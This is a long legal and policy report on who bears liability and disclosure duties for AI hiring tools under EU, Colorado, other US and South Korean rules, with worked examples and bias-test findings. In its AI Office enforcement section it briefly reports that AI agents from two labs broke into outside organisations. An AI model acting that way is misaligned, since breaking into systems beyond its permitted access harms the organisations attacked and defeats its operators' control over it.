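The amendments also add breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) to the €15 million category. From December 2027, a vendor that wrongly refuses to cooperate, or a supplier that refuses the written agreement, could be fined. The new wording covers "providers and operators", which under the Act's definitions includes model providers but may not include a company that supplies only a dataset or a search service.

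It is less clear who would fine the model provider. Article 25 is in the high-risk chapter, which national authorities generally enforce, while only the Commission enforces the chapter on general-purpose AI models. If enforcement is split this way, a national authority could fine a model provider for refusing a written agreement but could not act on inadequate Annex XII documentation.

The AI Office has fuller powers over the systems it supervises itself. It can inspect premises, order access to a system, make a company's promises legally binding, and recover its enforcement costs from a company that broke the rules. If a company ignores its decisions, the Office can also impose daily penalty payments of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover.

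### What the AI Office has done about models so far

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties of model providers since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists its main powers as evaluating models, restricting access to them, and fining their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. In September a Commission spokesman said it could also withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (Mayer Brown, 2026, *EU AI Act News*). The provider of a hiring tool built on one of these older models may therefore have to wait for the model's documentation.

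The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests indicate that the Office expects providers to have drafted their documentation and either signed the code of practice or found another way to comply. The Office has also opened a complaint tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers. The software firm could presumably use that channel today if its model provider sent a poor Annex XII package or none.

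The best-known requests concern security. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents broke into outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Commission's Henna Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, noted that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. According to Uuk, by late November the Commission had asked both companies for more detail, including how many incidents had occurred and what they had changed since.

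As of early December 2026, the Office does not appear to have fined a model provider or recalled a model. None of its publicised questions to the two companies concerns what a model provider tells firms that build hiring tools, so these first months are weak evidence of how strictly it will enforce that duty.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The most important recent change to private claims is Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive. It replaces a 1985 law designed for physical, stand-alone products (Wolf Theiss, *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026*, 2026). Manufacturers are liable for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, 2025).

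Software now counts as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it through the cloud. The software firm is the manufacturer of its ranking tool, and the language model is a component. If a defect in the model makes the tool defective, the injured person can sue the firm, the model provider or both for the full amount. The model provider has a defence if the fault lies in the design of the finished tool or in instructions the firm gave, so it would probably argue that the firm's prompt was at fault.

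A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. Open-source software developed and supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a firm that builds it into a paid product is liable for the result.

The directive also helps claimants with proof. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* points out that courts can require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would matter for server logs and prompt histories. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

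- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence the court ordered;
- the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both once the claimant shows that they are likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The rule on safety requirements could make the AI Act's conformity assessment relevant to private claims, because a firm that skipped required testing might have to prove that its product was not defective.

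#### How many states have adopted it

Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were aiming to adopt their laws in the autumn, so more states may have finished since.

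If a state misses the deadline, a claimant there cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. The court would apply existing national law and interpret it in line with the directive as far as the wording allows. The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so older products stay under the old rules even where a state meets the deadline.

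#### Why the directive rarely helps a rejected applicant

The directive compensates three kinds of damage: death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property; and the loss or corruption of data that the claimant does not use professionally. According to its recitals, pure economic loss, privacy breaches and discrimination do not by themselves create liability.

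A wrongly rejected applicant has lost a chance of a job and its salary, and a wrongly flagged suspect may have lost time, reputation or liberty. None of these losses is on the list of recoverable damage, however badly the tool performed and however weak the assessment was. The presumptions do not help, because they concern defects and causes, and the claimant has no recoverable damage.

Some decisions do lead to a listed kind of damage. A rejected applicant may develop depression that a doctor diagnoses, but she must still show that the rejection caused it and persuade a court that the CV-ranking tool lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. Police may injure a suspect during an arrest, but an officer's own decision comes between the software and the injury.

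The directive works much better for a tool that allocates shifts. If a fault makes the tool assign a driver three night shifts without rest and the driver crashes, the claim resembles an ordinary claim about faulty machinery.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have covered some of the missing claims. It concerned fault-based claims under national law, where recoverable losses can go beyond injury and property damage. The Commission's announcement gave discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as an example of a case the directive would make easier.

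The proposal would not have created a new right to compensation. It would have changed how a claimant proves a case, in two ways:

- **Disclosure.** A court could order the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence about it. If the defendant refused, the court would presume that it had breached the relevant duty of care.
- **Causation.** If the claimant proved fault, such as a breach of certain AI Act duties, the court could presume that the fault had caused the system's output. The claimant still had to show that the output had caused the damage.

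Under the proposal, the rejected applicant could have used a missing bias test as evidence. She would have needed to show that the software firm had broken its duty to test, that this failure was reasonably likely to have affected her score, and that the score had led to the rejection. The court could then have presumed that the missing test affected the score, a link that an outsider can almost never prove. She would still have needed a national law that compensates a lost chance of employment. The proposal would have helped her less against the model provider, because its special rules were written for high-risk systems before the AI Act had a chapter on models.

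In its work programme of February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no foreseeable agreement, and it completed the withdrawal in October 2025. Axel Voss, who was responsible for the proposal in the European Parliament, wanted to keep it. The Commission was also promoting simpler rules for business at the time, so critics saw the withdrawal as part of a wider retreat from regulation. Industry groups and some governments had argued that the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive were enough. That argument is fair for physical injuries but much weaker for hiring, because the Product Liability Directive excludes the losses that applicants usually suffer.

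### Equality law and its shifted burden of proof

EU equality directives ban discrimination in recruitment on grounds of sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. They apply whatever technology an employer uses and regardless of the AI Act's dates. They also cover indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot show that the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A tool that marks down applicants for career breaks could indirectly discriminate against women, who take more of them.

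The applicant first has to establish facts that suggest discrimination, and the employer must then prove that none occurred. In the earlier example with 1,000 applicants, a cut-off score of 70 put 30% of the men and 18% of the women on the shortlist. Those figures would probably be enough to shift the burden of proof to the employer, which could not defend itself by blaming the software. It would have to justify the criterion, which is difficult if neither the employer nor its supplier knows what raised an applicant's score.

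The figures are hard for applicants to get. In *Meister* (C-415/10, 2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, or why. However, a court may consider an employer's refusal to disclose any information when deciding whether the burden of proof has shifted. An applicant who knows only that she was rejected therefore has a weak case until she, an equality body or a court obtains the employer's data.

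Applicants usually sue the employer, because it makes the hiring decision. Whether they can also sue the software firm depends on national law, and US courts are considering a comparable theory of vendor liability. A claim against the model provider would be harder still, because the provider supplied neither the selection criterion nor the cut-off.

Even a successful claim may bring only modest compensation. Under the directive on sex discrimination, states generally may not cap awards in advance, except where the employer proves that the applicant's only loss was its refusal to consider her application. This often means that she would not have got the job anyway.

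### SCHUFA and the producer of a score

People can also bring claims under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. The person must have safeguards, normally including the right to human review. Many employers assume that a recruiter's sign-off exempts their tool from this rule.

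The Court of Justice weakened that assumption in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) in December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a low score. SCHUFA refused to explain the score in detail and argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that the borrower would otherwise have no effective protection, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated and the agency would have no duty to explain it.

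The same reasoning seems to apply to hiring, although the case concerned credit. If a recruiter opens only the CVs that score 80 or more, everyone below that line is rejected on the score alone. The tool's logs would be good evidence of whether recruiters made the real decisions. If recruiters had changed the ranking for only three applicants in 1,000, the employer would struggle to argue that they did.

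It is harder to say who is responsible for that automated decision. Most GDPR duties towards individuals fall on the controller, the party that decides why and how to process personal data. SCHUFA built scores from its own records and sold them to many customers, so it was clearly a controller. The software firm usually handles CVs on the employer's behalf, as a processor, and the employer would then be responsible for the decision. The firm's position is closer to SCHUFA's if it keeps its own profiles of applicants and sells scores from them to several employers.

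*SCHUFA* probably does not make an ordinary model provider the decision-maker, unless the provider sells its own scoring service and decides how that service uses applicants' data. The software firm wrote the prompt, and the employer chose to rank people. The model provider normally processes each request under instructions and may not know that it contains a CV. The argument for treating the provider as the decision-maker is that its model calculates the score, and the Court wanted to prevent the party with the relevant knowledge from escaping responsibility. The provider would become a controller if it used the CVs to train its next model, but only for that training.

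An applicant can seek compensation for a breach of the GDPR, including for non-material harm such as distress. The Court of Justice has set no minimum level of seriousness for the harm, but the applicant must prove actual damage and that the breach caused it. A processor is liable only if it broke its own duties or departed from lawful instructions. The police fall under a separate directive that also provides compensation for unlawful processing, so a wrongly flagged suspect may have a claim against the police force even without a physical injury.

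### What the applicant can find out

An applicant needs to know why she scored badly before she can judge whether any of these claims is worth bringing. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract of about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A mathematical formula is not enough, because an ordinary person could not understand it. Explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result may be enough.

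The software firm could produce that kind of explanation by running its paired bias test on the applicant's own CV. If she scored 71 with a two-year career break and 82 without it, and the cut-off was 80, she would know that she missed the interview because of the break. She would also have strong initial evidence for a discrimination claim. The test would not show how the model arrived at either score, so it may not fully explain the "procedure and principles" the Court meant.

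The judgment also limits the use of trade secrets to withhold information. A controller that relies on a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests. This works for a credit agency that owns its formula, but an employer that licenses a language model cannot hand over information that only the provider has. The judgment places no duty on a model provider that is not a controller. The AI Act's disclosure duties and the contracts between the companies therefore affect what an applicant can learn.

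#### The right to an explanation under Article 86

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation from the deployer. It applies when the deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this one does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it also helps where a recruiter actually weighed the score against other evidence. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively.

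Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), an Austrian government manual, gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 86, and the later amendments did not move the article's own date. But the article covers only high-risk systems, so a private employer probably owes no explanation under it for a hiring tool before December 2027. The employer may never owe one for an older tool that stays exempt from the high-risk rules.

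### How contracts move the cost

The companies can agree among themselves who bears a loss. Their contracts can include an indemnity, which is a promise to reimburse the other party for certain claims, or a liability cap, which limits how much one party can recover from the other. The injured person did not sign these contracts, so they do not limit her claim. The Product Liability Directive expressly prohibits manufacturers from excluding or limiting their liability to her by contract.

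Suppose a court orders the employer to pay a group of applicants €600,000 for discrimination. The software firm has promised to indemnify the employer, but only up to one year's fees of €50,000. The model provider has given the firm a similar promise with a cap of €20,000. If both indemnities apply in full, the costs are:

| Company | Pays out | Recovers | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | €600,000 | €50,000 | €550,000 |
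| Software firm | €50,000 | €20,000 | €30,000 |
| Model provider | €20,000 | €0 | €20,000 |

The applicants receive the full amount from the employer. The model provider pays about 3% of it, even if its model caused the whole problem. The provider may pay nothing if the software firm broke the provider's usage policy, or if the provider's standard terms cover only copyright claims. A contract can also require the software firm to reimburse the model provider for claims arising from the firm's product.

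A start-up may also be unable to pay even a capped indemnity, so a large employer has reason to ask about insurance. Reed Smith advises companies to review their indemnities and to secure access to the information they would need to defend a claim. That access may help the employer more than a slightly higher cap, because the employer must disprove discrimination once the burden of proof has shifted. National law determines whether a company can pass on a regulatory fine by contract.

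### One rejected applicant's possible claims

The table applies these rules to the woman who scored 71. She returned to work after a two-year career break, the recruiter never opened her CV, and she has no diagnosed illness. The software firm processes CVs for the employer, and the model provider only supplies the model.

| Claim | Employer | Software firm | Model provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex discrimination | Her best claim, once she has figures or a test result that shift the burden of proof | Depends on national law | Very unlikely |
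| Explanation of the score under the GDPR | Good claim, because the score decided the outcome in practice | None while it is only a processor | None while it is only a processor |
| Compensation under the GDPR | Possible if the employer broke the rules on automated decisions and she proves damage | Only if it broke its own duties or ignored instructions | Same limits, or if it unlawfully used her CV for its own purposes |
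| Explanation under Article 86 | Not yet, and perhaps never for an older tool | None | None |
| Product liability | None, because it did not make the tool | None, because she has no listed damage | None, for the same reason |
| Negligence under national law | Possible in some states | Difficult where the law does not compensate purely financial loss | Even harder, because she must trace the loss back to the model |

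## How US and Korean rules divide the same duties

If the software firm sold its ranking tool in Denver or Seoul, it would not have to complete a conformity assessment. Colorado requires documents and notices but no testing. South Korea requires risk measures, but certification is voluntary. The US federal government makes each agency test the AI it uses, including AI it buys.

### Colorado's 2024 Act

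Colorado came closest to the EU's approach with Senate Bill 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), it was the first comprehensive state AI law in the US. It covered systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, important decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and legal services.

Both developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable discrimination by the system. The Act presumed that a company had done so if it followed the detailed requirements. Colorado's "developer" is roughly the EU's provider, so the software firm would have counted as a developer. It would have had to tell the employer what kinds of data the tool was trained on, what the tool's limits were, and how the firm had evaluated it for performance and discrimination before release.

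The employer would have needed a risk management programme and an impact assessment, repeated every year and after any substantial modification. Some smaller employers would have been exempt. Unlike the EU, Colorado placed the recurring assessment on the company using the tool, which knows its own applicants but usually knows less about the software than its developer does.

### The repeal and xAI's lawsuit

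The 2024 Act never came into operation. According to an overview on Mondaq, legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, and after attempts to amend it failed, a working group that met in autumn 2025 drafted a replacement. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) also describes pressure from Washington. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 singled out the Act as excessive regulation, and the Justice Department intervened to support a constitutional challenge that Elon Musk's company xAI filed in April 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April.

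Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. It does not repeal the old provisions until 1 January 2027, six months after they were due to start, so the court order still mattered after the signing.

xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's 2024 AI Act was continuing as of 8 October, according to Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that the suit could delay the new law. But the new law drops the 2024 Act's duty of care, so to stop it, xAI would probably have to show what is wrong with the new law's document and notice requirements.

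### When a tool "materially influences" a decision

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions on education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. It does not list policing or the courts, and it drops legal services, which the 2024 Act included.

The law regulates "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT) used to "materially influence" one of these decisions. The output must be more than a trivial ("de minimis") factor, and it must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The law excludes tools used solely to summarise or organise information for human review. That exclusion might cover many ordinary uses of an AI office assistant, but it would not cover asking the assistant which of five candidates is best.

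How trivial is trivial? In its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the Colorado Department of Law, which the attorney general heads, offered two answers:

- Under Standard 1, an output is de minimis only if its effect is trifling or incidental. It can count even if other factors mattered more.
- Under Standard 2, an output is de minimis if it was not a substantial factor. It may fail to count if other, independent information played a significantly larger role.

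Both standards presume that the output materially influenced the decision if the output concerns the person, the decision-maker saw the output or received information screened by it, and the decision is consistent with it. Under Standard 2, an employer can rebut the presumption by showing that a recruiter with the necessary authority and knowledge independently reviewed other substantial information that supported the decision.

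The department chose Standard 2 in a revised draft of 6 October, according to Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce. Crenshaw welcomes the choice but objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. Some arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose a recruiter and a tool each select 10% of applicants, entirely independently of each other. They will still agree about most people:

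0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82

82% of the decisions would be consistent with the tool's output even though the tool had no influence on them. Still, it seems fair to make the employer produce the records that could rebut the presumption, since the employer has them and the attorney general does not.

The woman who scored 71 on the ranking tool has a strong case for coverage, because the recruiter never opened her CV and so could not have reviewed anything besides her score. According to Crenshaw, consistently applied hard cut-offs also count as rebuttal evidence under the revised draft. The August notice gave the example of a minimum grade average, which is a fact about the applicant. A cut-off of 80 on the tool's score is different, because the dispute is about the influence of that score.

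If the recruiter had read her CV carefully and also seen the score, the law might not apply to the employer at all under Standard 2. She would then get neither the notice nor the explanation, even though the score might still have changed the decision.

### What the developer must hand over

From 1 January 2027, a developer must give each deployer:

- the tool's intended uses and its known harmful or inappropriate uses;
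- the categories of data used to train it, as far as the developer knows them;
- its known limitations and risks;
- instructions for use, monitoring and human review;
- the information the deployer needs for its own notices to individuals.

Under Colorado's law, the developer must also notify deployers within a reasonable time of updates likely to affect the tool's results, including changes to model parameters. Annex XII of the EU Act gives integrators no such right to notice. But the Colorado duty is owed to deployers, and the software firm can pass on only what its model provider has told it.

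Nothing in this list requires developers to run tests. As under the EU's Article 25(2), only known limitations are covered, which gives developers a reason not to look for gaps between men's and women's scores, although the risk of a discrimination claim gives them a reason to look. The Colorado Department of Law asked whether its rules should require developers to disclose their tests and results, or to admit that they had performed none. Developers could easily meet the second requirement, and an employer would learn a great deal from the admission.

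### General-purpose models and repurposed tools

In Colorado, a company that supplies a component counts as a developer only if it designed, marketed, configured or contracted for the component to be part of a covered tool. The company is exempt if someone integrated the component without its actual knowledge. A model provider could be a developer if it advertises its API for screening applicants, but not if it sells the API for general use and does not know what a software firm is building with it.

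This differs greatly from the EU, where a model provider must give integrators the Annex XII documentation whatever they build. Colorado's exemption also gives a model provider a reason not to ask its customers what their products do.

A separate exclusion for general chatbots covers technology that answers consumers' questions or generates content for them, if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its usage policy prohibits using the content in such decisions. As under paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines, a vendor does not qualify merely by not mentioning hiring.

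An employer that repurposes a chat assistant may have to complete a full conformity assessment in the EU, but not in Colorado. Colorado treats anyone who substantially modifies a tool so that it becomes covered as a developer, except when a company develops the tool and uses it internally. An employer that turns an assistant into a ranking tool for its own recruiters therefore remains a deployer. It must give notices and keep records, but nobody has to write the developer's documentation, because the vendor never offered the assistant for that purpose.

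The attorney general's draft rules are meant to improve the flow of information between companies. The August version of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) adds a category that is not in the statute, the "midstream developer", for a company that integrates covered technology into its own covered product. The department gives the example of a company that builds an application on other companies' language models. A midstream developer must reasonably obtain the upstream developer's documents and pass them on.

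That example describes the software firm almost exactly, but the rule may not help the firm much. If the model provider is exempt because it did not know about the hiring tool, it never had to write the documents that the firm is supposed to obtain. The draft allows for this by requiring the firm to obtain them only "to the extent possible".

### Notices, explanations and human review

The employer must notify applicants before using the tool, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the tool materially influences a rejection, the employer has 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language. It must also explain the applicant's rights and how to request more information, such as the tool's version, developer and data sources.

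The August draft would add the principal reasons for the decision and any score behind it. The woman with the career break would learn that she scored 71 and which data produced the score. Crenshaw opposes giving people their final scores on request, arguing that the scores could help someone reverse-engineer a proprietary model. A single score reveals very little about a model, although a person who collected thousands might learn more.

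In Colorado, a rejected applicant can have factual errors corrected, but not scores or opinions. She can also ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have training and the power to change the decision, must consider the primary evidence, and must not default to the tool's output. This standard is demanding, but employers must offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". An employer that rejected 5,000 people might argue that reviewing all their applications would defeat the purpose of the tool. Colorado's review also begins only after an adverse decision, whereas Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires oversight while the system is in use.

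### Penalties and shared fault

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. A breach counts as a deceptive trade practice under Colorado's consumer protection law, which allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Each affected consumer can count as a separate violation, so an employer that failed to notify 300 rejected applicants could in theory face $6 million. Companies usually get 60 days to fix a correctable breach, unless they acted knowingly or repeatedly, but that provision expires in 2030. The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the first financial year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time post.

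SB 26-189 creates no new right to sue, but people keep their existing claims under discrimination law. In those cases, it requires courts to divide fault between developers and deployers, which the EU has not done. If a court awarded $600,000 and found the employer 70% at fault, the employer's share would be $420,000 and the software firm's $180,000. The law also voids contract terms that would make one company pay for the other's discriminatory conduct. In the earlier European example, liability caps left the software firm with a final cost of only €30,000.

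A developer is liable only for uses it intended, marketed, configured or contracted for. An employer that repurposes an assistant, or uses a hiring tool against its instructions, is therefore likely to bear the whole loss.

### The case for the narrower law

The sponsors argued that people who lose a job or a home through an automated decision deserve to know the criteria and to correct mistakes. The sponsors also wanted a law that businesses could reasonably comply with, according to the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The law firm Taft reports in *Colorado Act Legislation* that many in the technology industry expected the 2024 Act to drive companies out of the state. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the new law drops the duty of care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments.

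There is a reasonable argument for this. A small employer that buys a ranking tool can rarely produce a useful impact assessment of a language model, and if required to write one, it may do little more than repeat the vendor's marketing material. Telling an applicant why she was rejected gives her information she can act on, and discrimination law still applies.

EPIC, a privacy group that commented on the rules with two consumer and children's organisations, replied in October that deployers could use parts of the draft to avoid responsibility. The wider weakness is that individual explanations rarely reveal unequal treatment. The woman with the career break can learn her own score, but not what share of women and of men reached the shortlist. Detecting unequal treatment requires comparing the groups, which SB 26-189 does not require anyone to do.

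Businesses also have complaints, mainly about timing. The attorney general must adopt the final rules by 1 January, and Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months after their publication. The department has instead said it will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but that statement is not binding.

### AI that federal agencies use

The main US federal rules apply to the government's own AI. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued Memorandum M-25-21 on 3 April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on people's rights or safety. Uses presumed to be high-impact include law enforcement tools, such as those that assess the risk posed by individuals, and decisions about hiring, promoting or dismissing federal staff.

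The agency must test the system under conditions that reflect its real task before using it, write an impact assessment, monitor results, train the operators, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. If it cannot inspect the model, it must test it another way, such as by sending queries and studying the answers, or by giving the vendor test data to run. This addresses the problem of a model available only through an API, which the EU Act leaves the downstream provider to solve. An agency that bought the ranking tool would test it on its own applicants.

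Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to put these practices in place, and they must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, for example if it would seriously obstruct critical operations. The agency therefore tests its own systems and decides when to grant itself a waiver. The memorandum does not bind state or local police, the federal courts or private employers, and it excludes national security systems.

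A companion memorandum on procurement, M-25-22, requires agencies to seek contract terms that let them monitor and evaluate the product and meet the high-impact requirements. This applies to contracts from solicitations issued since about October 2025. Vendors may not train commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent. Vendors' disclosure duties depend largely on the contract, so a large agency may obtain much more information than a small one.

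Both memoranda were in force in December 2025, when OMB added a third, M-26-04, on buying large language models. It implements an executive order on ideological neutrality in AI and also tells agencies to obtain each model's acceptable use policy and a model, system or data card. Agencies get these documents whether they buy from the model provider or through a reseller, but the documents don't have to cover how the model scores job applicants.

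### California and Illinois

California has two sets of rules that affect hiring. In one, the state's Civil Rights Council amended its employment discrimination regulations from October 2025 to cover automated decision systems. The regulations treat an employer's "agent" as an employer, and a vendor can be an agent if it performs a traditional employer function, such as screening applicants. The vendor could therefore share liability with its customer. The plaintiff in *Mobley v. Workday* is pursuing the same theory under federal law. A company that supplies only the model is much less likely to be an agent.

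The regulations do not require anti-bias testing, but under them a discrimination claim can take into account whether a company tested, how good the testing was, and how the company responded to the results. This gives employers a reason to test even though no authority asks for a report. New York City does require an independent bias audit of certain hiring tools.

The California privacy agency's rules on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's law, but cover fewer tools. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that California covers only technology that substantially replaces human decision-making. If a recruiter knows how to interpret the score, reviews it with the other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result, California's rules don't cover the tool, though Colorado's law may. The California rules also exempt businesses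 below certain revenue and data-use thresholds, whereas Colorado's law has no size limit.

Where the California rules do apply, the employer must tell applicants in advance how the tool works and offer either an opt-out or a human appeal. It need not offer either if it uses the tool solely to assess ability to do the job and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. An employer would need evidence to rely on this exception, which gives it another reason to test the tool. The employer must also carry out a risk assessment. A business that trained such a tool on personal information and supplies it to others must give its customers the available facts they need for their own risk assessments.

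Illinois puts its duties on the employer alone. Since January 2026, an amendment to the state's Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in recruitment, promotion or dismissal, and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. Employers must also tell people that they use AI for these purposes. The amendment does not require the vendor to document or test anything, so an employer that wants information about the model has to negotiate for it.

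### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. Its list of "high-impact" uses includes decisions that significantly affect individual rights, such as hiring and loan assessments, and the analysis of biometric data for criminal investigations or arrests. The list omits much of what the EU's policing list covers, including tools that evaluate evidence or predict reoffending without biometrics, and does not name the courts.

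The Act places its duties on two kinds of "AI business operators". A developer creates AI and supplies it. A utilisation operator, which some English translations call a deploying operator, offers products or services that use AI supplied by a developer. The company behind the model is the developer, and the software firm is a utilisation operator, although the EU would call it a provider. An employer that only uses the ranking tool is probably a "user" in Korean terms and owes no operator's duties, so most of what the EU requires of deployers has no Korean equivalent.

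An operator must check in advance whether its product is high-impact, and it can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm the answer. The EU leaves this classification to the provider. If the product is high-impact, the operator must:

- establish and carry out a risk management plan;
- be able to explain, as far as technically possible, the result, the main criteria behind it and the training data in outline;
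- protect users and arrange human supervision;
- keep documents showing what it has done.

The Act only requires operators to try to obtain certification and to try to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they offer the product. Public bodies must give preference to products that have had a rights assessment, which gives vendors a commercial reason to do one. But a private employer can still buy a ranking tool that nobody outside the software firm has examined, as in the EU. Unlike in the EU, the firm does not have to sign a declaration that the tool meets a set of requirements.

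The Korean Act has no standard information package like Annex XII for companies that build on a general-purpose model. A model's developer has separate safety duties if training used at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Those duties cover the model's own risks and reporting to the ministry, and do not require the developer to tell the software firm how the model treats CVs. A general-purpose model below the threshold may still fall under transparency rules for generative AI.

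The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. Fines apply to a few breaches, such as failing to tell users that a product relies on high-impact AI or ignoring a corrective order. The ministry announced a grace period of at least a year, so fines are unlikely before late January 2027.

### The regimes compared

The table covers hiring, policing and the courts only.

| Regime | Uses covered | Who must test or assess before use | What the developer must hand over | General-purpose model's developer |
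|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | All three | The provider; some deployers also assess effects on rights | Instructions to deployers | Owes integrators the Annex XII package for any use, unless an open-source exemption applies |
| Colorado's 2024 Act (repealed) | Hiring | The deployer, through an impact assessment | Data summaries, limits and how it evaluated the system | No separate regime |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Hiring | Nobody | Uses, data categories, known limits, instructions and updates | Covered only if it meant or offered the model for such decisions |
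| US federal memoranda | Federal hiring and policing | The agency | Mostly what the contract requires | Use policy and a model, system or data card, under M-26-04 |
| California | Hiring | The employer, through a risk assessment, if the privacy rules apply | Facts for the customer's risk assessment, in some cases | No separate duty in these rules |
| Illinois | Hiring | Nobody | Nothing | No duty |
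| South Korea | Hiring and biometric policing | The operator manages risks; certification is voluntary | No standard package | Safety duties from 10²⁶ training operations |

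## What experiments show about added guardrails and human review

The software firm cannot inspect the model behind its ranking tool, but it can send the model thousands of CVs and study the scores. Researchers have run many such tests, and the results suggest that a firm can find serious faults from outside in one particular combination of model, prompt and filter. Ruling faults out is much harder, because a small change to any of the three can produce a bias that the earlier test did not detect. Most of the published tests also use models older than those on sale in December 2026, so they are more useful for designing tests than for predicting how current products behave.

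### CVs that differ only in the name

Researchers usually give a model pairs of CVs that differ only in a name or another sign of the applicant's group. In 2024, Wilson and Caliskan tested three models that match CVs to job descriptions. According to the University of Washington, the models favoured white-sounding names 85% of the time and female names 11% of the time.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked fourteen chat models whether to invite applicants to a phone interview, using 24,024 pairs of applicants per model and about 6,000 real US job advertisements. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, invited applicants with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names. The models from 2024 onwards showed either no clear gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black-sounding names.

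The average gap understates how many decisions depend on the name. GPT-3.5-turbo gave the two applicants different answers in 1,396 pairs, or 5.8% of the total. The white applicant got the interview in 953 of these pairs and the Black applicant in 443:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12%

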